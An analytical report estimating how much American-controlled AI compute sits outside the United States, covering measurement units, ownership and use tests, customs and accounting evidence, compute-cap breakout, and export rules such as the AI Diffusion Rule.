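# American-controlled AI compute outside the United States through 2030

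## What American-controlled compute is, and why its location matters

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Companies headquartered in the United States own or operate most of the world's supply. Most of their chips are in American data centers. The rest are in Europe, the Gulf, Asia and elsewhere, where another government makes the law and has authority over the land, the grid connection and the border. Location matters little to a user who reaches a chip over the internet, but it could matter a great deal in a crisis, especially if states had agreed to limit AI training and one of them decided to break the limit.

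### Chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running a model. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the best-known ones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia had sold about half of those chips but accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity, so chip counts are a poor measure of who has how much compute.

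The usual remedy is to express every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (operations on numbers eight binary digits long) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses figures from specification sheets and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for running models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

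Companies and governments tend to announce data centers in gigawatts, the electrical power a site can draw. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a gigawatt can support about 500,000 chips. Epoch AI defines IT power as the power available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling. Total facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity. A developer who promises "one gigawatt" may mean a gigawatt of IT power, or a gigawatt of total facility power with as little as 670 megawatts for IT. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

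The two units rank countries differently because some chips do more work per watt than others. China has around 5% of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American company SpaceXAI runs about 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power in Memphis, or about 1,175 per megawatt. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 81,000 on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Similarly, a site in Abilene, Texas, has about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as one that Huawei runs in Wuhu, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

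Applying that ratio to a country with 11.5% of the world's gigawatts gives it 5% of the world's H100-equivalents. The close match is partly luck, since China also runs Nvidia chips and other countries still run old ones, but the size of the effect is about right. The 5% figure is probably low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates just over 5% for the end of 2025 but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since estimated those at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

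### Owner, operator and user

A data center usually involves several companies, which may be from different countries. One may own the building, another the chips, a third may run the site, and a fourth may rent the computing power. Whether the compute counts as American depends on which of these companies we consider.

Under the ownership test, compute belongs to the country where the owner of the chips has its headquarters. This is the easiest test to apply, because purchases leave traces in company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of world compute at the end of 2025. But owners rent out much of their compute. Epoch AI's total for China excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a chip that an American cloud company rents to a Chinese customer counts as American.

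The operation test is based on which company runs the site. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They defined operators broadly, as companies that ran a facility or provided cloud services from it, but could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. The operation test yields rough estimates when so little information is public.

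Under the use test, compute belongs to whoever has the right to run work on it, normally through a lease. This test comes closest to showing who can train a model, but it is the hardest to apply because AI developers seldom disclose what they rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute they have from spending and power capacity. The results differ greatly from those of an ownership test, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Google DeepMind has no access to much of what its parent company owns.

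A hypothetical data center outside Lisbon has 100 megawatts of IT power and, at the density of the Memphis site, about 118,000 H100-equivalents. A Portuguese property company owns the land, the building and the chips. An American cloud company operates the site, and an American AI developer has leased all of the capacity for ten years. This compute is Portuguese under the ownership test, American under the operation test, and American under the use test until the lease ends. If the cloud company had bought the chips and rented only the building, the compute would be American under all three tests, even though the site would look the same from outside.

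The closest real case is a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, where G42, an Emirati AI company, will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Counting American-controlled compute by who owns the chips would exclude this site, while counting by who uses them would include all of it. Chips are also often owned by one company and used by another within the same country, but this doesn't affect national totals. In Memphis, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor among their users, but all three companies are American.

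American-controlled compute means AI chips that a company headquartered in the United States owns, operates or holds on a long exclusive lease. This definition includes the Lisbon site, and any figure based on it should state which test was used. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of compute sovereignty: the territory where the compute is located, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. A definition based on the vendor's nationality would be broader still, and would count nearly all advanced compute outside China as American because American companies design the chips. That gives the US government influence over future sales, but it doesn't entitle any American company to use a chip that has already been sold.

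### Headquarters and territory

The Lisbon site is tied to the United States through two companies and to Portugal through its location. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study, draw this distinction for the whole AI supply chain. A country's headquarters territory covers the activities of firms based there, wherever they take place, while its production territory covers activities on its soil, whoever owns them. The two can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions in the supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that "neither connection alone establishes government control."

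Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may also claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues describe data center operators as "jurisdictional hooks" for claims based on nationality. The US government could use an American operator to demand records from a foreign site or restrict who uses it. If the site were in Portugal, the Portuguese government could make its own demands, and the two sets of demands might conflict. Richardson and colleagues write that which government prevailed would depend on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

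Who can run the machines also matters. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to monitor and control the computing, network and energy systems. At the Lisbon site, the American operator would hold the passwords and the monitoring software, while Portuguese institutions would have authority over the electricity supply and the police. Either side could stop the work, so neither could easily keep it going if the other objected.

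### The offshore share

The offshore share is a ratio:

offshore share = American-controlled compute outside the United States ÷ all American-controlled compute

Suppose American companies control 20 million H100-equivalents, 4 million of them abroad, so the offshore share is 20%. If the amount abroad doubles to 8 million while the amount at home triples from 16 million to 48 million, the offshore share falls to 14%. News of large foreign projects is therefore weak evidence that the share is rising.

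Some published figures resemble the offshore share but have a different denominator. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but that figure covers every owner's chips, and the remaining 28% includes China's. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, by investment value. Converting that figure into an offshore share would require the size of the foreign total and the amount of American-controlled compute in the United States.

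The numerator and denominator of the ratio must also describe the same stage of construction. An announced project is a public promise, a built one is physically complete, and a running one has power and working chips. Epoch AI projects that the Abu Dhabi site may reach 1,000 megawatts in early 2028, but it adds nothing to running capacity while it is under construction. Dividing announced gigawatts abroad by running gigawatts at home would greatly overstate the share. Even chip sales overstate working capacity, because delivered chips may still be waiting for installation.

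The choice of unit matters less here than in the comparison with China. Europe 2031 compares the United States with Europe in gigawatts because both rely on the same hardware. That reasoning holds for chips of the same age, but newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. The projection for Abu Dhabi implies about 2,020 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,175 in Memphis today. If sites abroad open later than domestic sites and use newer chips, their share of gigawatts will understate their share of compute.

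### Compute caps and breakout

A compute cap is an international limit on the size of AI training runs or on the stock of AI chips. Negotiators would measure a run's size in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made such a limit its main provision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would immediately rule out new runs as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1,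 which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. It counts each H100 as performing 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, 16 of them running continuously would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while the Memphis site would take about fifteen minutes. A state that lets large data centers keep serving existing models could therefore still break the cap quickly, and the treaty's other members have to plan for that.

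Breakout capacity is the compute a state could quickly turn to a forbidden training run after leaving or breaking a cap. Breakout time is how long the state would need to finish that run. The term comes from nuclear arms control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it there as the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. In the analogy, training corresponds to enrichment and chips to centrifuges. The analogy fails in one respect, because once somebody publishes a trained model, others can use it without the compute that went into training it, and uranium has no equivalent.

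Scher and colleagues raise breakout as an objection to their own plan. If countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others ample time to step in. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can continue using today's AI. That leaves less time to respond to a violation, and they trust verification and the political will to enforce the rules to make up for it.

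Growth in compute would make that bet riskier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause frontier AI together while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the leader, which stays paused. If it cheats two years into the pause, it needs 5.74 months because it has far more chips. With the leader's compute from the start, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts, but the mechanism is general. The more compute a country can use, the less time its rivals have to respond.

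The United States may find it harder to use chips abroad than chips at home, where it would face no rival authority. The draft treaty would oblige every party to prevent forbidden development within its own borders. If the United States broke out of the treaty and Portugal stayed in, Portugal would have a legal duty to stop the United States from using the Lisbon site for forbidden development, and could do so by sending inspectors or cutting the power. Washington could give orders to the American operator, but it could not protect the building.

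The argument for counting American-controlled chips abroad in full is that Americans can use them remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, notes that location does not necessarily determine who uses a machine, because many are available through the cloud. American staff could start a run in Lisbon from California, and a short run might finish before the host government understood what it was. How far to discount a chip abroad thus depends on the host and the length of the run. If every host shut off every American chip on its soil, the United States would lose at most the offshore share of American-controlled compute. It might recover part of that loss by taking over foreign-owned chips on American soil.

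## How much of it is outside the United States today

No public dataset appears to measure directly what share of American-controlled AI compute is outside the United States. Customs offices record which country a chip enters but not which company will control it. Estimates of chip ownership group chips by the location of the owner's headquarters and don't show where the chips are. Lists of data centers often give both the location and the owner, but only for sites that researchers have found. Company accounts separate assets in the United States from assets elsewhere but combine chips with land and offices. Together, these sources suggest that the share outside the United States is between 10% and 22.5%, and most likely around 15%, if American companies own 80% of the world's AI compute.

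### Customs records

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and cross at least one border before anyone uses them, so customs records give a rough picture of where they go. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that uses these records, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the main results. The explorer also includes domestic production, because a Huawei chip that stays in China never appears in trade statistics. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries.

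The 18% includes every AI chip in Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and Southeast Asia, whoever owns, operates or rents it. It is therefore an upper limit on American-controlled compute abroad under the ownership, operation and use tests, as long as American companies have very few AI chips in China. That is probably the case, because the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

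Published trade statistics list a type of product, a value and two countries. They don't show whether a server entering Ireland will belong to Microsoft or to an Irish university, or whether it contains the latest chips or much older ones. To turn the value of a shipment into H100-equivalents, a researcher has to assume a mix of chips and a price for each. If buyers in one country pay more for the same chips, perhaps because they buy through resellers, an estimate that assumes the same prices everywhere will overstate that country's compute.

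Many chips also cross borders inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that semiconductor statistics miss around $50 billion of net US imports of chips of all kinds because the chips arrive as parts of other goods. The estimate assumes that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips because it has about a quarter of the world's GDP. AI chips mostly travel in servers or on circuit boards, so counting only loose chips would miss most of them. Including servers requires separating AI servers from ordinary ones, and customs codes don't always distinguish the two.

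Shipments also don't always stay in the country that first records them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Isabel Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An estimate based on the Malaysian records would count the missing servers as still in Malaysia and make the 18% too high. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that all the compute smuggled to China through 2025 amounts to roughly 3% of the world's stock, so even if the customs estimate missed all of it, the correction would only lower the 18% to about 15%.

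### Ownership estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each vendor has sold, mainly from the vendor's revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The headline figure is the median result, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give the range. For example, the median for Google's own chips, called TPUs, is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

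By this method, Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts this at roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Other Epoch AI publications give or imply somewhat different totals. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gives more than 15 million, while the estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the stock implies 22 million.

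The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which brings the American total to 74%. Chinese companies had just over 5%. The remaining fifth belongs to CoreWeave (an American company that rents out AI chips), other cloud companies, and a large group of buyers that Epoch AI labels "Other." This remainder probably includes chips smuggled into China, which the Chinese figure excludes.

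Subtracting 3 percentage points for smuggled chips leaves about 17 points between American owners and owners from the rest of the world. If American companies own a third of this, they have about 80% of the world's compute, and if they own half, about 83%. The 80% figure is cautious, because CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, is American, and many of the smaller buyers presumably are too.

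The main gap in these estimates is location, which Epoch AI leaves out of scope. It says only that building data centers in other countries is "fairly common for the US hyperscalers." The rise from 63% to 71% is not evidence that more or less American compute is abroad, because it would be the same wherever the new chips were installed.

Ownership also differs from control in ways that affect the total. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. Epoch AI attributes those chips to the neocloud, so the American total omits any that Microsoft rents from a European neocloud. Some sites have several owners, and Epoch AI attributes these informally to the technology company, without applying a strict legal test. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, for example, will have outside investors. Hyperion doesn't affect the offshore share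 because it is in the United States, but a joint venture abroad could.

The estimates also exceed the number of chips in use, because vendors record a sale when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. The data include chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but omit others, such as those Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Adding those would raise the American share slightly.

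### Counts of known clusters

A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on the same task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a list of clusters that Epoch AI compiled from public sources and kept updating after the study came out. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on the list, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because, at the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of compute has roughly quadrupled since then.

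In principle this is the best kind of data for the purpose, because an entry can record a cluster's location, owner, users, chips and power capacity together. The offshore share would be the total for American-owned clusters in other countries divided by the total for all American-owned clusters. However, coverage is uneven because companies like to announce record-breaking training clusters but publish much less about the many smaller sites where they run models for customers. Those smaller sites are probably more widely spread across countries, so a list of known clusters is likely to understate the share abroad. This may be one reason countries other than the United States and China have 10% of the compute on the list but 18% in the customs data.

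Coverage of China is especially poor. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same list for their charts, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because the list includes only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The list also misses clusters in other countries, so China's true share was not necessarily above 15%. But because coverage is incomplete, we can't use the difference between 15% in the cluster data and 10% in the customs data to measure how much China's share has fallen.

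### A ranking that counted planned sites

Epoch AI's list includes both existing and planned clusters. TRG Datacenters' widely copied ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, combined the two, using 746 clusters from the list to rank countries by total H100-equivalents. The United States came first with 39.7 million and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. The Emirati figure alone is higher than any of the estimates of the world's total stock at the end of 2025. The ranking's ten countries total about 79 million, roughly four times the world's stock.

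Two sites that Epoch AI lists as planned account for nearly all of the Emirati total. One is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, which Epoch AI lists at 20 million H100-equivalents. The other is the second phase of Stargate UAE, the data center that OpenAI will use, which is due in 2029 and listed at 2.5 million. Epoch AI describes both figures as very rough guesses based on the stated power capacity and completion date.

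The ranking also counted part of the campus twice. Stargate UAE is on the 5-gigawatt campus, so its 1 gigawatt is already included in the campus's entry. This explains why the Emirates have 6.4 gigawatts in the ranking, when even the completed campus would have only 5.

The same mistake affected other countries' totals in the ranking. The table compares those totals with the capacity of the planned sites on Epoch AI's list, in millions of H100-equivalents.

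| Country | Total according to TRG Datacenters | Planned sites on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

South Korea ranks fourth only because of a single 3-gigawatt proposal. The American total of 39.7 million H100-equivalents is also too high, and it probably includes a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI listed at 20 million and rated as unlikely. The next-largest American sites on the list have about 5 million each, so the total would be hard to reach without that campus.

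China came seventh, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI had ranked it second in the world using the same list. The list has few planned Chinese projects, so adding planned sites raised other countries' totals much more than China's. The Federal Reserve staff avoided this problem by charting existing and planned clusters separately and leaving China out of the chart of planned ones.

The ranking's chip counts should have raised doubts about its compute total for the Emirates. It lists about 188,000 AI chips there, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s to reach that total. On Epoch AI's list, an Nvidia GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. The mismatch is probably because entries for distant projects give a power capacity but no number of chips, so they added to the compute total but not to the chip count.

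Most of the Emirati compute in the ranking did not exist, so taking the ranking at face value would seriously overstate the offshore share. Treating all of that compute as American-controlled would put 23.1 million H100-equivalents abroad and 39.7 million at home, for an offshore share of 37% before counting any other country.

### Company accounts

American accounting rules require listed companies to report the long-lived assets they hold in the United States, such as buildings, servers and chips, separately from those they hold in other countries. Unlike the other sources, these audited annual figures cover both who owns the assets and where they are.

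Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the most useful example because Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026) gives the following figures, which include property and equipment after depreciation as well as operating leases.

| Long-lived assets | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $139.0 billion | $195.3 billion |
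| Other countries | $45.6 billion | $66.5 billion |
| Share in other countries | 24.7% | 25.4% |

Alphabet's assets abroad grew by 46% in 2025, compared with 41% in the United States, so the share abroad rose by less than one percentage point. Of the $77 billion in assets that Alphabet added, 27% was abroad.

The share of Google's AI compute that is abroad may differ from 25%, because the assets also include offices, land, network equipment and the servers that run Gmail and YouTube, and Google had data centers in other countries long before the current demand for AI chips. Even recent spending goes partly to things other than AI compute. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI examined the $68 billion of physical assets that Microsoft added in the second half of 2025, excluding replacements for retired goods. Servers, AI chips and other IT equipment accounted for 57% of this growth, and buildings accounted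 for 39%.

The mix of assets could easily differ between countries. Alphabet doesn't publish the mix by country, but suppose, for illustration, that IT equipment makes up 57% of its assets in the United States but only 40% of its assets abroad, where it has more offices and older data centers. Then only 19% of its IT equipment would be abroad, even though 25% of its assets are. If the newest AI chips went mainly to American sites, the share of AI compute abroad would be lower still.

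Book value also falls with age. If a company writes off a server over six years, the server loses half its book value in three years, although it may run as fast as ever. Sites with older equipment therefore look smaller in the accounts than they did when they opened. On the other hand, a dollar spent on new chips buys much more compute than a dollar spent on old ones did. Accounts also include spending on unfinished buildings, where no chips are running yet, and leave out leases that haven't started.

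Google has about a third of the compute that the five hyperscalers own, and the other four may have a larger or smaller share of theirs abroad. The customs data suggest that their average is below Alphabet's 25%. If all five had 25% of their compute abroad, that would be a quarter of their 71% share, or about 18% of the world's compute. This would account for every AI chip outside the United States and China, leaving none for CoreWeave's foreign sites, European cloud companies, Gulf governments or Japanese universities. So either Alphabet has more of its business abroad than the others do, or its foreign assets contain less AI compute per dollar than its American ones, or both.

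### Upper and lower bounds

The customs and ownership figures together limit how large or small the offshore share can be. Let A be the percentage of the world's compute that American companies own, and let x be the part of it that is outside the United States, in percentage points of the world total. Then:

A − 72 ≤ x ≤ 18

offshore share = x ÷ A

If A is 80, American companies own 80% of the world's compute, but only 72% is in the United States. Even if they own every AI chip in the country, they must have at least 8% of the world's compute elsewhere. They can have at most 18%, because that is all the compute outside the United States and China. The offshore share of their compute is therefore between 10% (8 ÷ 80) and 22.5% (18 ÷ 80).

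The lower bound depends heavily on A, while the upper bound hardly changes.

| American companies' share of world compute (A) | Points abroad (x) | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 18 | 4% to 24% |
| 80% | 8 to 18 | 10% to 22.5% |
| 85% | 13 to 18 | 15% to 21% |
| 90% | 18 | 20% |

The calculation doesn't work if A is above 90%, because American companies would then have to own chips in China. The broader definition of American-controlled compute raises A by including chips that American companies rent from foreign owners. If those chips brought A to 85%, the offshore share would be at least 15%.

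Both bounds also depend on the 72% and 18% from the customs data. If 75% of the world's compute were in the United States and 15% outside both countries, the range for A = 80 would be 6% to 19%. The cluster data from May 2025, with 75% in the United States and 10% outside both countries, would give 6% to 12.5%, but those data probably miss many of the smaller sites abroad.

The dates don't match either. The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI published the customs estimate in October 2026 and updated it in November. This gap matters because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the stock would double in nine months, and about half of the world's compute at the end of September 2026 would have been too new for the ownership estimate. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's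 TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about half as much as all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

If the hyperscalers' share kept rising at its 2024–2025 pace, it would have gained another 3 points by then. With A at 83%, the offshore share would be between 13% and 22%. Growth in AI developers' own purchases makes less difference. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, but a chip has an American owner whether it goes to Anthropic or to a hyperscaler.

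The estimates also use different units, which could introduce errors. The ownership estimates start from chip counts, while the customs estimate is derived from trade records that must be converted to compute. If the conversion gives too much weight to older or more expensive chips, it will overstate how much compute the countries that buy them have. If foreign sites take longer than American ones to connect to the grid, the offshore share of running compute will be lower than the offshore share of delivered compute.

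Neither end of the 10% to 22.5% range is very plausible. An offshore share of 10% would mean that foreign companies own no AI chips in the United States, but they do business there too. Epoch AI's cluster list, for example, includes a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey that the Dutch company Nebius planned to open in 2026. Alphabet's accounts also point to a higher figure. If a quarter of Google's compute is abroad, Google accounts for about 6 of the 8 points abroad. The other American companies, which together own 55 points, would then have only 2 points abroad, or less than 4% of their compute. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services all over the world. The argument is weaker if Google's foreign assets include few AI chips, but even 15% of its compute would be nearly 4 points.

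The upper end, 22.5%, would require American companies to own every AI chip outside the United States and China, and foreign companies to own 10% of the world's compute, all of it in the United States. European, Gulf and Asian companies and governments have some AI chips at home, so the true figure must be lower.

In a more realistic case, American companies own 82% of the world's compute and foreign companies own 2 points in the United States. American companies then own the other 70 points in the United States and 12 points abroad, so about 15% of their compute is offshore. Owners from other countries have the remaining 6 points outside the United States and China. Moving a few points between groups changes the offshore share by several percentage points, so anything from 10% to 20% is consistent with the evidence.

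The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. American companies held 12% of that total outside the United States, or 2.4 million, a little more than twice the present capacity of SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. If that share stayed the same while the world's stock doubled, they had nearly 5 million abroad by the end of September 2026.

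## What sends American chips abroad and what keeps them at home

If about 15% of American-controlled compute is abroad, the offshore share rises only when more than 15% of new capacity goes abroad. For the share to reach 20% as total compute doubles, American companies would have to put 25% of the new capacity abroad. Alphabet put 27% of its added assets abroad in 2025, but those assets include offices and land. Companies choose their next site largely by how soon it can open. Money, users and data laws also matter, and export rules can override all of these factors.

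### Power, permits and time

A data center that opens late earns less over its life, because better chips come out and competitors sign up customers in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, estimates that a year's delay costs a data center more than $500 million, or more than 5% of its total value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power to open a year sooner.

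Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI compute. Suppose a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, and the owner writes them off over six years. The chips then cost $2.5 billion a year. If the site draws 700 megawatts on average and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $370 million a year. Doubling the power price would add $370 million, about 15% of the annual cost of the chips.

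Waits for a grid connection or a permit can therefore push a project abroad even if American power is cheap. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, warns that permitting and other regulation could limit how much energy the United States can supply to large AI data centers.

However, major projects still move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which is largely why the two top Carnegie's ranking of countries by competitiveness. Germany, where projects take longest, ranks lower. The American lead is fragile, since a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India would rise from fifth to second if it sped up its projects by a year, and the Emirates would fall to fourth if war in the Middle East slowed theirs by a year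 and a half.

American delays push capacity abroad only if they are longer than delays elsewhere. They also vary within the country, so a company that can't get power in Virginia may go to Texas instead of Finland. A ranking of this kind shows how attractive a country is for one project, not how many projects it could take. Finland uses about 10 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a few gigawatt-scale sites would greatly increase demand on its grid.

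### Foreign money

Some governments offer capital, quick permits and available power. According to Egan, this combination is why several nondemocratic countries could build data centers large enough to train the most advanced models. For example, the deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia announced in May 2025 includes over $80 billion of cross-border AI investment through agreements between companies.

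That is a large sum, but the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment, or about 2% of US GDP. They can pay for their own sites. Foreign money probably matters more to AI developers that rent most of their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because it can pay for chips they couldn't afford to buy.

Who pays for the chips also affects whether the compute counts as American. A foreign state fund that buys chips will usually want to own them, as G42 probably will in Abu Dhabi. Its money therefore tends to raise the offshore share only under the use test.

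### Users and data laws

Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Frankfurt is about 6,500 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to get there and back. This delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. It matters more for live speech, and for software that sends a model many short requests in a row. Training doesn't involve users, so being near them is no reason to train a model abroad.

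Data residency laws require companies to keep certain data in a particular country. India's central bank, for example, requires payment companies to store payment data in India. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is less strict and lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions. Such laws mostly affect where a company runs a model for a bank or a hospital. They create demand for sites in many countries, each sized for local customers, but it is hard to estimate how many gigawatts the laws account for.

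Some governments also want compute that no American company controls, and Egan reports that even close allies are calling for it. An American cloud company can comply with a residency law by building a data center in the country, but it can't meet this demand, because its headquarters would still be in the United States. If these governments succeed, more compute will be outside the United States, but less of it will be American-controlled.

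### Scale and security at home

The largest American projects are so big that it is hard to build abroad at the same pace. Excluding one rumored campus, the biggest planned American sites on Epoch AI's list would each have about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice the total that American companies probably owned abroad at the end of 2025. For every such site at home, American companies would have to add almost 900,000 H100-equivalents abroad to keep the offshore share at 15%. Big sites also suit large training runs, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links within a site are faster than links between sites.

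Security is another reason to keep chips at home. To run a model in another country, a company has to copy the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to chips there. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Serving users from nearby requires storing the weights in more places, which increases the risk of theft, so a company may prefer to run its older models abroad and its newest ones at home.

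### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government can influence these choices through export controls, because American law covers advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave two aims: to keep such an important technology from moving offshore, and to make sure that AI everywhere "runs on American rails." The rule tried to balance the first aim, which favors keeping chips at home, with the second, which favors sending them abroad.

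Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim of the rule was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that earlier controls targeted China and a few other countries, while this rule also determined where everyone else could install chips and how many.

The rule let large companies avoid applying for a license for every shipment. A company based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could apply to become a "universal validated end user." Approval would let it build data centers almost anywhere except China and other countries under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists the ceilings an approved American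 company would have faced. The table applies them to a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google owned at the end of 2025.

| Where the chips are | Limit on the company's total AI compute | With 5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | At most 50% | At most 2.5 million |
| Countries other than the United States and the 18 partners | At most 25% | At most 1.25 million |
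| Any single country in that second group | At most 7% | At most 350,000 |

The 50% ceiling in effect limited each company's offshore share, but only loosely. A company with 15% of its compute abroad could have doubled its total and put 85% of the new chips in other countries without exceeding the ceiling. Even Alphabet, with about 25% of its long-lived assets abroad, was only halfway to the limit.

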